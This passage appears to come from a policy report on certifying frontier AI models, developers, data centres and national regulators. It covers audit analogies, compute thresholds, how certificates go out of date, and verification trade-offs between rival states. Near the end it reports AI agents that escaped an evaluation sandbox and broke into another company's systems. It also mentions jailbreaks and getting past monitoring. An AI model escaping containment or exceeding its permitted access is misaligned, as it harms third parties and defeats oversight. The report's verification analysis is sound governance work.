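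The results of IMO audits are less public than those in aviation. IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* provides for each government to designate a person authorised to access audit material, and the IMO's periodic summaries of audit findings are anonymous. X might like this arrangement for its AI regulator, but Y would learn little from a summary that didn't name X, so it would need at least to see the full report.

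The IMO cannot punish a country that falls out of compliance with key standards, but ports can detain its ships or refuse them entry. Ships that have called at that country's ports can also face costly inspections and delays elsewhere. Shipowners therefore have a reason to press their government to improve. A could likewise press X's government if losing the certificate meant losing foreign customers, but it would have much less reason to if that government were its main customer.

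The FATF calls its audits "mutual evaluations" because countries assess one another. It checks each country's rules against 40 recommendations and separately judges whether those rules work. It can put countries with weak measures on a public "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, compared with 36% in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess, so it is hard to tell how much the improved rules have achieved.

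AI would have the same difficulty. Aviation auditors can compare their scores with decades of accident figures, but an AI catastrophe of the kind that worries Y may never have happened. If X scored 90% and nothing went wrong for five years, the regulator might be excellent or A might have been lucky.

### Whether there is a standard to certify against

In 2023, Trager and colleagues thought leading AI states would probably soon combine licensing, or something close to it, with liability. The United States has not done so, and would therefore fail the example standard at the first question.

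A less demanding standard might find more support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine sets of rules and proposals as they stood in June 2026: six American state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. Nearly all require security measures too. An international body could turn these into a checklist fairly quickly.

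The nine disagree about which models should be on the list. Suppose A used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train M, at a cost of $70 million. A also spent $300 million on computing for all its models that year and had revenue of $2 billion.

| Rule | Test | Covers M? |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues' example | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | At least 10²⁵ FLOP, or named by the European AI Office | Yes |
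| California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer with revenue of at least $500 million | No |
| Michigan's H.B. 4668 (not yet law) | More than $5 million of computing for the model, and more than $100 million for all the developer's models in 12 months | Yes |

CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, in May 2026, three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and around 15 with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The European threshold of 10²⁵ therefore covered about six times as many models as the Californian threshold of 10²⁶. In defining harm, American bills concentrate on catastrophes, such as incidents with more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU includes violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

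Jurisdictions disagree on whether to require independent testing, which matters most to a foreign government. Legislators in California and New York removed a requirement for outside evaluation before their bills became law, while Illinois kept one. The EU's code asks for outside evaluators but lets a developer do without them if it cannot find suitable ones or if its model resembles one already considered safe. If the IAIO adopted only the requirements everyone accepts, X could earn a certificate even if A were the only one evaluating its own models.

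The agreement among the nine documents may also be shallower than it appears. CSIS says they agree largely because the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in each discussion. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. None of the nine is Chinese, so the comparison can't show whether Beijing would accept the four shared measures.

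*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey of the rules of the EU and 19 countries that have no frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty have rules in at least three of the four areas it covers: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are guidance, strategies or bills.

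The rules on testing alone are weaker. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, only six of them binding. Two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, although the paper's summary attributes such a duty only to the EU. Ninety of the 136 allow or require the organisation to assess itself. Most provisions name a type of test, such as a search for dangerous behaviour, but don't specify what result would count as a failure. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

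The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute runs some of the most thorough tests anywhere, including trials of how much a model helps people do harmful things. But it has no statutory mandate, and it tests the models that companies choose to submit. Under the IAIO's rules, the country would score well for expertise and poorly for enforcement.

Formal law can also understate how strictly a state regulates. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". An auditor who counted only statutes would therefore rate Japan too low, but would rate many countries too high if they accepted every government's assurance that companies obey its guidance. Schwab and colleagues coded the texts of the rules and did not observe how the rules work in practice.

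Countries without a frontier developer matter more as markets that might refuse to buy M than as places where somebody might train it. To refuse it, they need import laws more than testing laws. The survey leaves out the United States and China, and the two comparisons together provide no evidence that those governments agree on any standard.

Most binding American rules on frontier models come from individual states, which complicates the American certificate. The IAIO could hardly certify California but not Texas if A could move its offices between them. A draft federal law released in June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, which would at least give the auditors one set of rules to examine.

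### The people who would judge the regulator

Most of the IAIO's evaluators would be lawyers and former regulators. They would check whether X's law lets inspectors enter A's offices and demand its records, whether a minister can overrule the regulator, and what happened the last time a company refused to cooperate. They would find the answers in statutes, budgets and case files, which X can show foreigners with much less risk than M's weights.

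They should also look at pay. In aviation, 45% of states do not ensure that their authorities can attract and keep enough qualified technical staff, and ICAO mentions competition from better-paid jobs in industry. The pay gap between regulators and industry is likely to be wider in AI. A regulator that loses its best testers every year may lack the staff to use its legal powers.

A regulator's independence from the industry matters as much as its skill. ICAO found that states have more difficulty supervising air traffic controllers when the same management runs both the aviation authority and the air traffic service. X would have a similar conflict of interest if the ministry that funds A also licensed M.

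Certifying states' regulatory systems would not require many auditors. ICAO (2025) lists between 14 and 29 auditors in each technical area, for a programme that covers nearly the whole world. Very few countries have a frontier developer, so a team of that size could spend months on each of those countries.

But lawyers can't tell whether the regulator's tests of M were hard enough, so the IAIO would need its own model testers. They could read the regulator's methods and try them on a model that anyone can download. Regulators could also review one another's work, as the organisations that certify electrical goods do under the International Electrotechnical Commission.

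A better check might be an examination in which the IAIO trains an openly available model to have a particular dangerous skill that normally stays hidden, then asks X's regulator to find out what is wrong with the model. Outside organisers test medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples whose contents the organisers already know. If the regulator missed the hidden skill, Y would have good reason to doubt its report on M.

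Passing would show that the regulator's staff are competent, but not that they had been equally thorough with M, because they would know which model was the test and which belonged to their country's most valuable company. To check this, the IAIO's testers would have to see the results for M and repeat some of the tests, so X would be giving foreigners the access that the arrangement was meant to avoid.

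## How quickly certificates go out of date and what renewal takes

Suppose evaluators issued correct certificates on 1 March for model M, developer A, site S and country X. By 1 June, some of them would probably be wrong. A might have retrained M, so the certificate would describe a model A no longer runs. Even if M were unchanged, someone might have found a way round its filters that would also have worked in March. M might also still pass every test, but progress elsewhere might have made the standard a poor guide to danger.

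A certificate can go out of date for different reasons, which need different remedies. If a developer changes a certified model, evaluators can test it again. If someone invents a better test, the certifying body has to retest every model it certified with the old one. If the standard itself is out of date, it has to be revised before testing the model again is of any use.

| Certificate for | The object changes | New methods reveal something missed | The standard no longer marks the risk |
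|---|---|---|---|
| M, the model | A fine-tunes M or gives it new tools. | Someone finds a jailbreak, or a better way to draw out a hidden skill. | The test becomes too easy to tell models apart. |
| A, the developer | A rewrites its safety framework. | Outside testers get past A's monitoring. | Rules written for chatbots don't suit AI agents that do A's research. |
| S, the site | The operator installs more chips. | Someone shows how to disguise training as ordinary use. | Developers can build a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows. |
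| X, the country | A new government repeals the law. | An accident exposes a fault that the regulator overlooked. | The law counts training compute and ignores run-time compute. |

The last entry describes current law: *Beyond Training* (2026) found no compute-threshold regime that attaches any duty to run-time compute.

Regulatory systems usually change slowly, but they can change suddenly. Executive Order 14110 was the main American framework for frontier AI until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Caputo notes that many of the rules it had called for stayed in place until the agencies withdrew them, so an auditor arriving that week would have found the framework only partly dismantled.

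Tests also go out of date. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced three benchmarks on which the best models had come close to full marks. On one of them, a mathematics competition, two models scored almost 97%. The questions may also have leaked into the training data. Renewing M's certificate may therefore require new questions, and a different score might then come from the change in questions rather than a change in M. To find out, the evaluators would have to give the new test to the old version of M, so someone would have to keep a copy of that version.

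### How long a correct certificate lasts

A simple model gives a rough idea of the timescale. If important changes arrive at random, on average r times a year, the chance that a certificate is still true after t years is:

chance still true = e^(−rt)

The chance falls to 90% after about 0.105/r years. The rates below are illustrative because nobody has measured them. A model that A is still developing might change six times a year, a company or a site once a year, and a state's legal system once every four years.

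| Important changes per year | Time until the chance falls to 90% | Chance still true after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 days | 0.2% |
| 1 | 38 days | 37% |
| 0.25 | 154 days | 78% |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a four-year certificate, which the EU's AI Act allows in some cases, would have only a 37% chance of still being true on its last day. At the fastest rate, there is a 39% chance that something important changes during a 30-day test. A would have to leave M unchanged during the test, or the evaluators might certify a model that no longer existed.

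The formula doesn't account for A choosing when to change M, which could be the day after the evaluators leave. It also leaves out that one new jailbreak can undermine dozens of certificates at once, so the risks to different certificates aren't independent. Finally, it treats a certificate as wholly true or wholly false, but an update that makes M better at hacking may leave the findings on biology intact. This is a reason to date each finding separately.

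### Models and data centres in 2026

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon replaced a related model, Argon, in the Gemini app. After that, a certificate for Argon would have given the app's users little information about the model they were using.

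At that pace, there would be about 30 releases a year, but it probably won't last. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes an earlier period with a rate of about 14 a year, during which the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its expected June release. Both rates are far above the assumption in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that a few companies would do frontier training runs "only once or twice a year". One training run can produce several releases, but evaluators would have to examine each release.

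Many of these releases change little. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's main index, one point more than Google's previous best. It also has four settings for how much work it does on a problem. On one test of visual reasoning, it scored 33.4% at the second-highest setting and 28.0% at the highest, so evaluators who tried only the highest would have underestimated it.

Data centres change quickly as well. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One site, Colossus 1, went from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to 200,000 the following February. An annual certificate for a site like S would have understated its capacity by half within six months. If S grew as fast as the record, a training run that takes 29 days now would take about nine days a year from now. Inspectors would then have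 to visit three times as often to have the same chance of catching it.

Growth in computing power can also make a certificate out of date when the model itself hasn't changed. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6 times in a year. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack in 1% of attempts. An attacker with the capacity to run 50 attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success. If that capacity grows 4.6-fold, the attacker can run 230 attempts and the chance rises to 90%, even though the model's weights and certificate are the same.

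The same growth would shorten the time available to respond to cheating during a pause in AI development. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries keep adding chips. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, and in Gan's example the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day.

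These figures come from assumed costs and benefits, and Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, faster than Epoch AI's recent estimates. With slower growth, the agreement should last longer. But the direction seems right, so an inspection schedule that is adequate in an agreement's first year may be too slow by the third.

### How a fixed limit drifts

Better algorithms put a compute limit out of date even if every site obeys it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then:

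compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

Suppose training a model with some dangerous skill takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the requirement falls threefold a year. After two years, it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Finishing the run within a year would then take about 900 chips instead of 8,000, and S could finish it in just over three days.

Threefold is near the low end of the estimates. The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight in that figure comes from the falling price of running models, so it is an imperfect guide to a limit on training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up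 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability.

| Yearly fall | Needed after one year (FLOP) | Needed after two years (FLOP) | Time until a limit is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 30 months |
| 3-fold (illustrative) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 12 months |
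| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The estimates differ so much because developers rarely publish their training compute, and because benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend. Some of the statistics are doubtful too. One method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time, and dropping that assumption might make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

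Researchers also disagree about what causes the fall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from a few inventions that help more as training runs get larger. In one of its experiments, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, a small hidden cluster would gain less from the latest methods than a frontier developer does, and an agreement that stopped training runs from growing might slow the drift by itself.

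That would be a weak basis for a treaty, because the paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stopped at about 10¹⁸. It also leaves out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gains.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If both trends continued for two years, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be nine times too high to catch every model with the dangerous skill and 25 times smaller than the largest runs. It would miss some dangerous models while covering many that were no longer at the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects its threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. A limit meant to prevent a particular danger has to fall, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

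Somebody needs the authority to change the compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that agencies can usually update a definition faster than legislatures can. In the EU, the Commission can revise the threshold without a full vote in Parliament. An early version of California's SB 1047 avoided the need for updates by also covering any model likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024, even if it used less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best.

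Any revision that X and Y must both agree to could take years. A treaty could instead cut the limit by two-thirds every January unless members voted otherwise, so that a deadlock would not leave an outdated limit in place. Members would still argue about the rate because the estimates are so far apart.

Lowering the limit also means covering smaller sites. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that small, unmonitored clusters will eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and that a single consumer chip might be enough if algorithmic progress went far enough. Barnett considers this progress almost impossible to reverse and expects that governments would have to restrict some of the research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

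### How much work renewal takes

If four developers each released eight models a year and each model took one team 30 days to test, testing would take 960 team-days a year, or about 2.6 teams working every day. If all four released models at Google's autumn pace, the body would need almost ten teams.

Testing would require spare teams because releases bunch together. Artificial Analysis published its results for OpenAI's new models on 17 November and for Neon the next day. If the 32 releases came at random, more than three models would be in testing at once about 27% of the time, and more than five about 5% of the time, so five teams would be safer than three. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, 32 tests would cost between $10 million and $19 million a year, roughly CAISI's whole budget.

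The other certificates need less frequent work, except at data centres where inspectors live on site. The schedules below are illustrative.

| Certificates for | Schedule | Work per year |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 32 releases, 30 days each | 960 team-days |
| Developers | Four companies, one 90-day audit each | 360 team-days |
| Facilities | Ten sites, two resident inspectors each | 7,300 inspector-days |
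| States | Ten countries, a two-week visit every two years | 70 team-days |

ISO management-system certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check in each year between full audits. Brundage and colleagues want frontier developers to have a deep review of governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. Two reviews a year would bring the developers' total to 720 team-days, not far below the total for models.

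State audits look cheap partly because they are rare. Nigeria's last two aviation audits were seven years apart. If a state's AI rules changed in some important way once every four years on average, a seven-year-old finding would have a 17% chance of still being true. The IAIO would have so few states to examine that it could afford to audit each one every year.

### Expiry, retesting and suspension

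An expiry date is most useful for catching changes that nobody reports. It requires someone to reassess developer A's safety culture even if A says nothing has changed. It works poorly for tracking changes to model M, because a certificate with a validity period short enough to be reliable would expire before evaluators could finish the next test.

For models, retesting after listed changes works better than relying on a fixed date. Brundage and colleagues also propose that developers warn auditors of such changes in advance. In aviation, similarly, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But nobody has agreed how large a change to an AI model should trigger retesting.

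Neon gained five points on the visual reasoning test but only one on a general index, which alone would seem too small a gain to justify a month of testing. A dangerous skill could also improve much more than the general index. The evaluators could give each release a three-day screening test and run the full test only if the screening results had changed. If a quarter of the 32 releases needed the full test, the year's work would fall from 960 team-days to 336.

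If evaluators screen each release only against the one before it, a developer could make ten small updates and end up with a very different model that has never had a full test. Evaluators should instead compare each release with the last version they tested fully.

Continuous monitoring shortens the time between a change and its discovery. By the decay formula, with six important changes a year, the body would have to notice and act on each one within roughly six days for its live certificates to be true 90% of the time. That is feasible for M's weights if a monitor on A's servers checks the fingerprint every day, and for the number of chips at S if the cameras work. Y can follow changes in X's published laws without anyone's permission. A decline in the standard of A's safety reviews would be much harder to detect from monitoring data.

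The certificate could lapse automatically when the monitor finds a mismatch. Brundage and colleagues call this live certification, in which a certificate is valid only while its stated assumptions hold. After a significant change, it is flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed the case. Automatic suspension would suit rivals because it would need no vote that X's diplomats could delay. Y would have to check a live register, since a printed certificate would prove very little.

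Automatic suspension could also make M less safe. Suppose A discovers a jailbreak and can fix it the same day, but the fix would change the fingerprint and A would lose its certificate. A might delay the fix until the evaluators were free. The rules should let A make an urgent safety fix immediately, provided that it tells the body the same day and submits the new version for testing within, say, two weeks. The body would also have to check every other model it had certified for the same jailbreak, including models that had not changed.

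## Which kind of certificate rival states could accept

Evaluators who inspect country X's AI to reassure country Y may find out too little to satisfy Y, or so much that they alarm X. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an agreement would save both sides a great deal of money. A certificate for frontier AI has the same difficulty.

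### What each side needs from a deal

Two conditions capture most of the argument. The detection condition is that cheating must not pay:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

The exposure condition is that X must still be better off after the inspectors have seen what they see:

benefit of the deal > harm from exposure

Giving the inspectors more access usually raises both the chance of detection and the harm from exposure.

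Suppose, for illustration, that the deal is worth $10 billion to X because Y's developers accept the same limits. X could gain $20 billion from a secret training run, but getting caught would cost it $50 billion in lost trade. The chance of detection must then be at least 40% (the gain divided by the penalty) for X to expect no profit from a secret run.

| Access for the evaluators | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Harm from exposure | Result |
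|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 10% | $5 billion | $1 billion | Fails: cheating pays |
| Visits to declared sites | 50% | $25 billion | $6 billion | Meets both conditions |
| Unlimited access | 90% | $45 billion | $25 billion | Fails: X would refuse |

Now suppose the secret run is worth $30 billion and nothing else changes. Deterring X then requires at least a 60% chance of detection, which site visits don't provide. Unlimited access still harms X by more than the deal is worth, so no level of access in the table works. The two countries could make the deal work by raising the penalty to $60 billion or by finding a form of unlimited access that does less than $10 billion of harm.

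False alarms can also prevent a deal. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never accuses an innocent state, but inspectors of AI training couldn't guarantee this, because the software that recognises training runs makes mistakes. If site visits had a 10% chance of wrongly triggering the $50 billion penalty, X would face an expected loss of $5 billion on top of the $6 billion from exposure. The total of $11 billion is more than the deal is worth to X, so an honest X would refuse.

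In the paper's more elaborate model, exposure matters because of what Y might do with the information. If Y learned enough, it might prefer attacking X or building up its own forces to keeping the deal, and X refuses access because it foresees this. The penalty for cheating is largely the loss of the deal, so Y has little to threaten X with if the agreement gives X little. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. X would open up until Y was almost certain to notice a violation, so Y wouldn't need to trust X at all.

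A penalty also has to be something the penalised state isn't already suffering, which weakens the threat of cutting off AI chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own. Losing access to a chip it hardly buys would not hurt China much.

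### Warships, missiles and Iraq

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three periods, including the years after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and that failure contributed to the invasion of 2003.

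Even if A loses its certificate for refusing to unlock a room, Y would be wrong to conclude that the room must contain a forbidden model.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of all its arms because they would have revealed its weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still the weaker power. The most successful agreement of the period limited only the building of large warships, which each country's spies could count without inspections.

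The superpowers behaved similarly during the Cold War. Most of their agreements covered arms that each side could monitor on its own. They rarely accepted inspections, and only when inspectors seemed unlikely to learn much beyond whether the other side was complying. For example, they agreed to inspections in a treaty on intermediate-range missiles once both sides judged that these would reveal little else.

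Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics for such failures. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opposition is hard to overcome because no acceptable inspection would satisfy the hawks on the other side. The historical record isn't enough to fully separate the two explanations, and Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study. But the cases vary widely, and their arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

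According to the paper, warships are much easier to limit than cyber weapons because they are large physical objects that look different from civilian ones. AI has some features of both. Site S is at least as conspicuous as a battleship, but model M is a file, and the same chips can train a chatbot or a hacking tool. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that states do not want to limit a technology's valuable civilian uses, which makes it harder to agree on simple rules such as a ban on large data centres.

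### How the four certificates compare

| Certificate for | What Y's evaluators would learn | What X could hide | Military projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, the model | What M can do, and perhaps how to get past its safeguards | Other models, or a stronger version of M | Covered only if X submits the military model |
| A, the developer | A's methods, plans, security and list of models | Work at other developers and in government laboratories | Covered only if A does the work and X lets the auditors see it |
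| S, the site | The number, type and location of the chips, and some of A's methods if they also check how A uses them | Undeclared sites, and some uses of declared chips | Covered if inspectors can enter military data centres |
| X, the country | X's laws, budgets and enforcement records | Anything its regulator misses or keeps quiet about | Excluded under the plan by Trager and colleagues |

Black-box tests of M reveal little about how A built it, so they come fairly close to meeting the exposure condition. The results may still be sensitive. If the evaluators report that M can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, Y learns what X can attack and which of its own controllers to protect. A list of jailbreaks would be even more useful to Y's hackers.

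Detection is the bigger problem for a model certificate, because tests of M cannot find a second model that A never submits. A's expected penalty for hiding that model is therefore zero, however large the penalty for being caught.

An audit of A has a better chance of finding the second model but exposes far more. Coe and Vaynman expect the harm to depend on what other secrets are "colocated" with what is inspected. It should be lower where civilian firms with no security role own the sites and a free press already reports on them, and higher where the government or the army runs the sites and hides much of its business. So the same audit could be tolerable to one country and unacceptable to its rival. A developer that also writes software for its country's armed forces would be a particularly hard case.

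Counting the chips at S is most like counting warships. Y can look for very large data centres by satellite without X's consent, so inspectors who visit S mostly confirm what Y suspects. Inspection harms X more if the inspectors also need M's weights and training data to check what the chips are computing.

The terms of the agreement also affect how closely inspectors have to look. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters less when both sides already have many. Similarly, a hidden site would add 5% to X's capacity if the agreement allowed it 20 sites like S, but might make X the only country able to train a frontier model if the agreement banned such sites.

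On these conditions, a count of chips at large sites looks like the easiest certificate for rivals to accept among those that give Y more than the word of X's own officials. A full audit of developers looks like the hardest. However, the count gives Y no information about what M can do.

### Trusting X's officials

A certificate for X's regulatory system would meet the exposure condition easily, since foreign evaluators would stay out of A's offices. But Y would then learn of a secret training run only if X's regulator both noticed it and reported it:

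chance of detection = chance the regulator notices × chance it reports what it notices

In the original example, cheating is worth $20 billion and the penalty is $50 billion. If the regulator noticed 90% of secret runs but X's government let it report only 20% of those, the chance that a run is reported would be 18%. The expected penalty would be $9 billion, so X would still gain by cheating. Under the same limit on reporting, a regulator that noticed every secret run would raise the expected penalty only to $10 billion. To deter X, the existing regulator would have to report about 45% of the runs it noticed.

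The chance that X's regulator will report a violation depends heavily on who is responsible. If A breaks the rules without the government's knowledge, X's officials may be as angry as Y's and have good reason to report it. If a minister approved the run, the regulator will probably keep quiet. A certificate for X could therefore give Y reasonable assurance about disobedient companies but very little about the government itself. Better laws and more staff would improve the assurance about companies without doing much for the assurance about the government.

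Suppose Y's own intelligence services also had a 30% chance of discovering the run, independently of the regulator. The combined chance of detection would be 1 − (0.82 × 0.70), or about 43%, and the expected penalty would rise to just over $21 billion, barely enough to deter X. A weak certificate can therefore still be useful to a country with good intelligence services.

Spies are an unreliable supplement, though. Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme for years after the Gulf War. Outsiders discovered them only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 2002, American intelligence was making the opposite mistake, presuming that defunct programmes were still running.

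### Ways to expose less

If X fears Y's inspectors, the evaluators could come from countries without a frontier developer. They would have less use for A's methods, and X would have less reason to see them as agents of its main rival. But Iraq's experience suggests that X might still distrust them. Iraq's inspectors worked for a United Nations commission, and Iraq still expected the United States to exploit what they found. Neutral evaluators might also have friends in Y's government, or hope for a job with one of Y's developers. Letting X reject a few individuals without giving reasons might help, as long as it could not keep rejecting people until only sympathetic evaluators were left.

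Holding the tests on A's premises would keep M's weights in the building, but it would shift some of the risk from X to Y. A's computers could record the evaluators' secret questions, and the evaluators would be relying on a machine that A had set up. They could instead bring their own computer, let X's engineers examine it on the way in, and have both sides watch its destruction at the end. X would have to trust that the machine had no hidden transmitter, but that is much easier to check than an evaluator's loyalties.

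X may find inspection easier to accept if its own inspectors can enter Y's sites. Reciprocity makes the deal more valuable to X and gives each side a way to retaliate if the other obstructs a visit. But it doesn't remove the basic conflict. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and they find that the main results still hold. Equal access can also expose one side more than the other. If A is a year ahead of Y's best developer, Y's inspectors will learn new ideas to try, while X's will mostly see things that A has already done. The leading country would probably want something extra in return, such as easier access to the other's market.

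The evaluators could also see a great deal but report only whether M passed. This would keep Y from learning M's exact abilities, provided the test and the pass mark were fixed in advance. If Y could keep choosing new pass marks, it could work out the score by halving the range of possible scores each time. Seven pass-or-fail results are enough to find a whole-number score between 0 and 100, because they can distinguish 2⁷, or 128, possibilities.

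Failing a test also reveals more than passing it. If a state's model failed a test of whether it could help build a biological weapon, a rival state would learn that the first state had a model with that ability, which the first state may have wanted to keep secret. The first state might then withdraw the model whenever it expected a bad result. The certifying body could announce only that the model had no certificate, without saying whether it had failed or been withdrawn, but the rival would probably suspect the worst in either case.

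Pass-or-fail reporting protects X only if the evaluators keep what they learn confidential, so it works much better with neutral staff than with Y's officials. In the version of the example where cheating is worth $30 billion, unlimited access failed because it did $25 billion of harm. If neutral evaluators and limited reports cut the harm to $8 billion without reducing the 90% chance of detection, both conditions would hold again. Nobody knows whether real precautions could reduce the harm that much.

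### What governments and companies have asked for

Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, as well as the European Commission, backed the call for control of frontier AI published on 22 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

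The call is clearest about testing models. It proposes mandatory tests before release, with qualified outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. It also calls for transparent safety measures from companies, which would suit a certificate for developers. It proposes that UN members consider an international body to verify compliance, but it does not specify whether companies or states would have to comply. The signatories could use their markets to put pressure on A, but without the United States and China, they could not send inspectors to most of the sites that matter.

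The following day, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and three company heads. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. Such licensing could apply to a model, a developer or both.

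Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company heads mostly wanted common standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for shared ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, which implies testing models. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, which is a standard for developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities and verify one another's commitments. The tests would apply to models, but verifying commitments might also require visits to data centres. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

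Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, suggested mandatory sharing of complete agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. This would not certify models, developers, training facilities or national regulators, but it would give outsiders evidence after an accident. Delangue had in mind an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they took about 17,600 actions over five days. A certificate issued at a model's release would have come too late to prevent that, but an audit of how the developer isolates its tests might have helped.

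Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had set out its own position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It asks for mandatory national rules in the United States and "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk and deciding when development should slow or stop, but it does not propose an international certifying body. If each country kept its own rules and regulator, other countries would need some way to judge whether those rules were equivalent, so the proposal fits best with certifying states. Certifying states also requires each state to place more trust in its rival's officials than the other options do.

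Britain's plan is harder to classify. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, but such an agreement could include any of the four certificates or none.

### Where the United States and China stand

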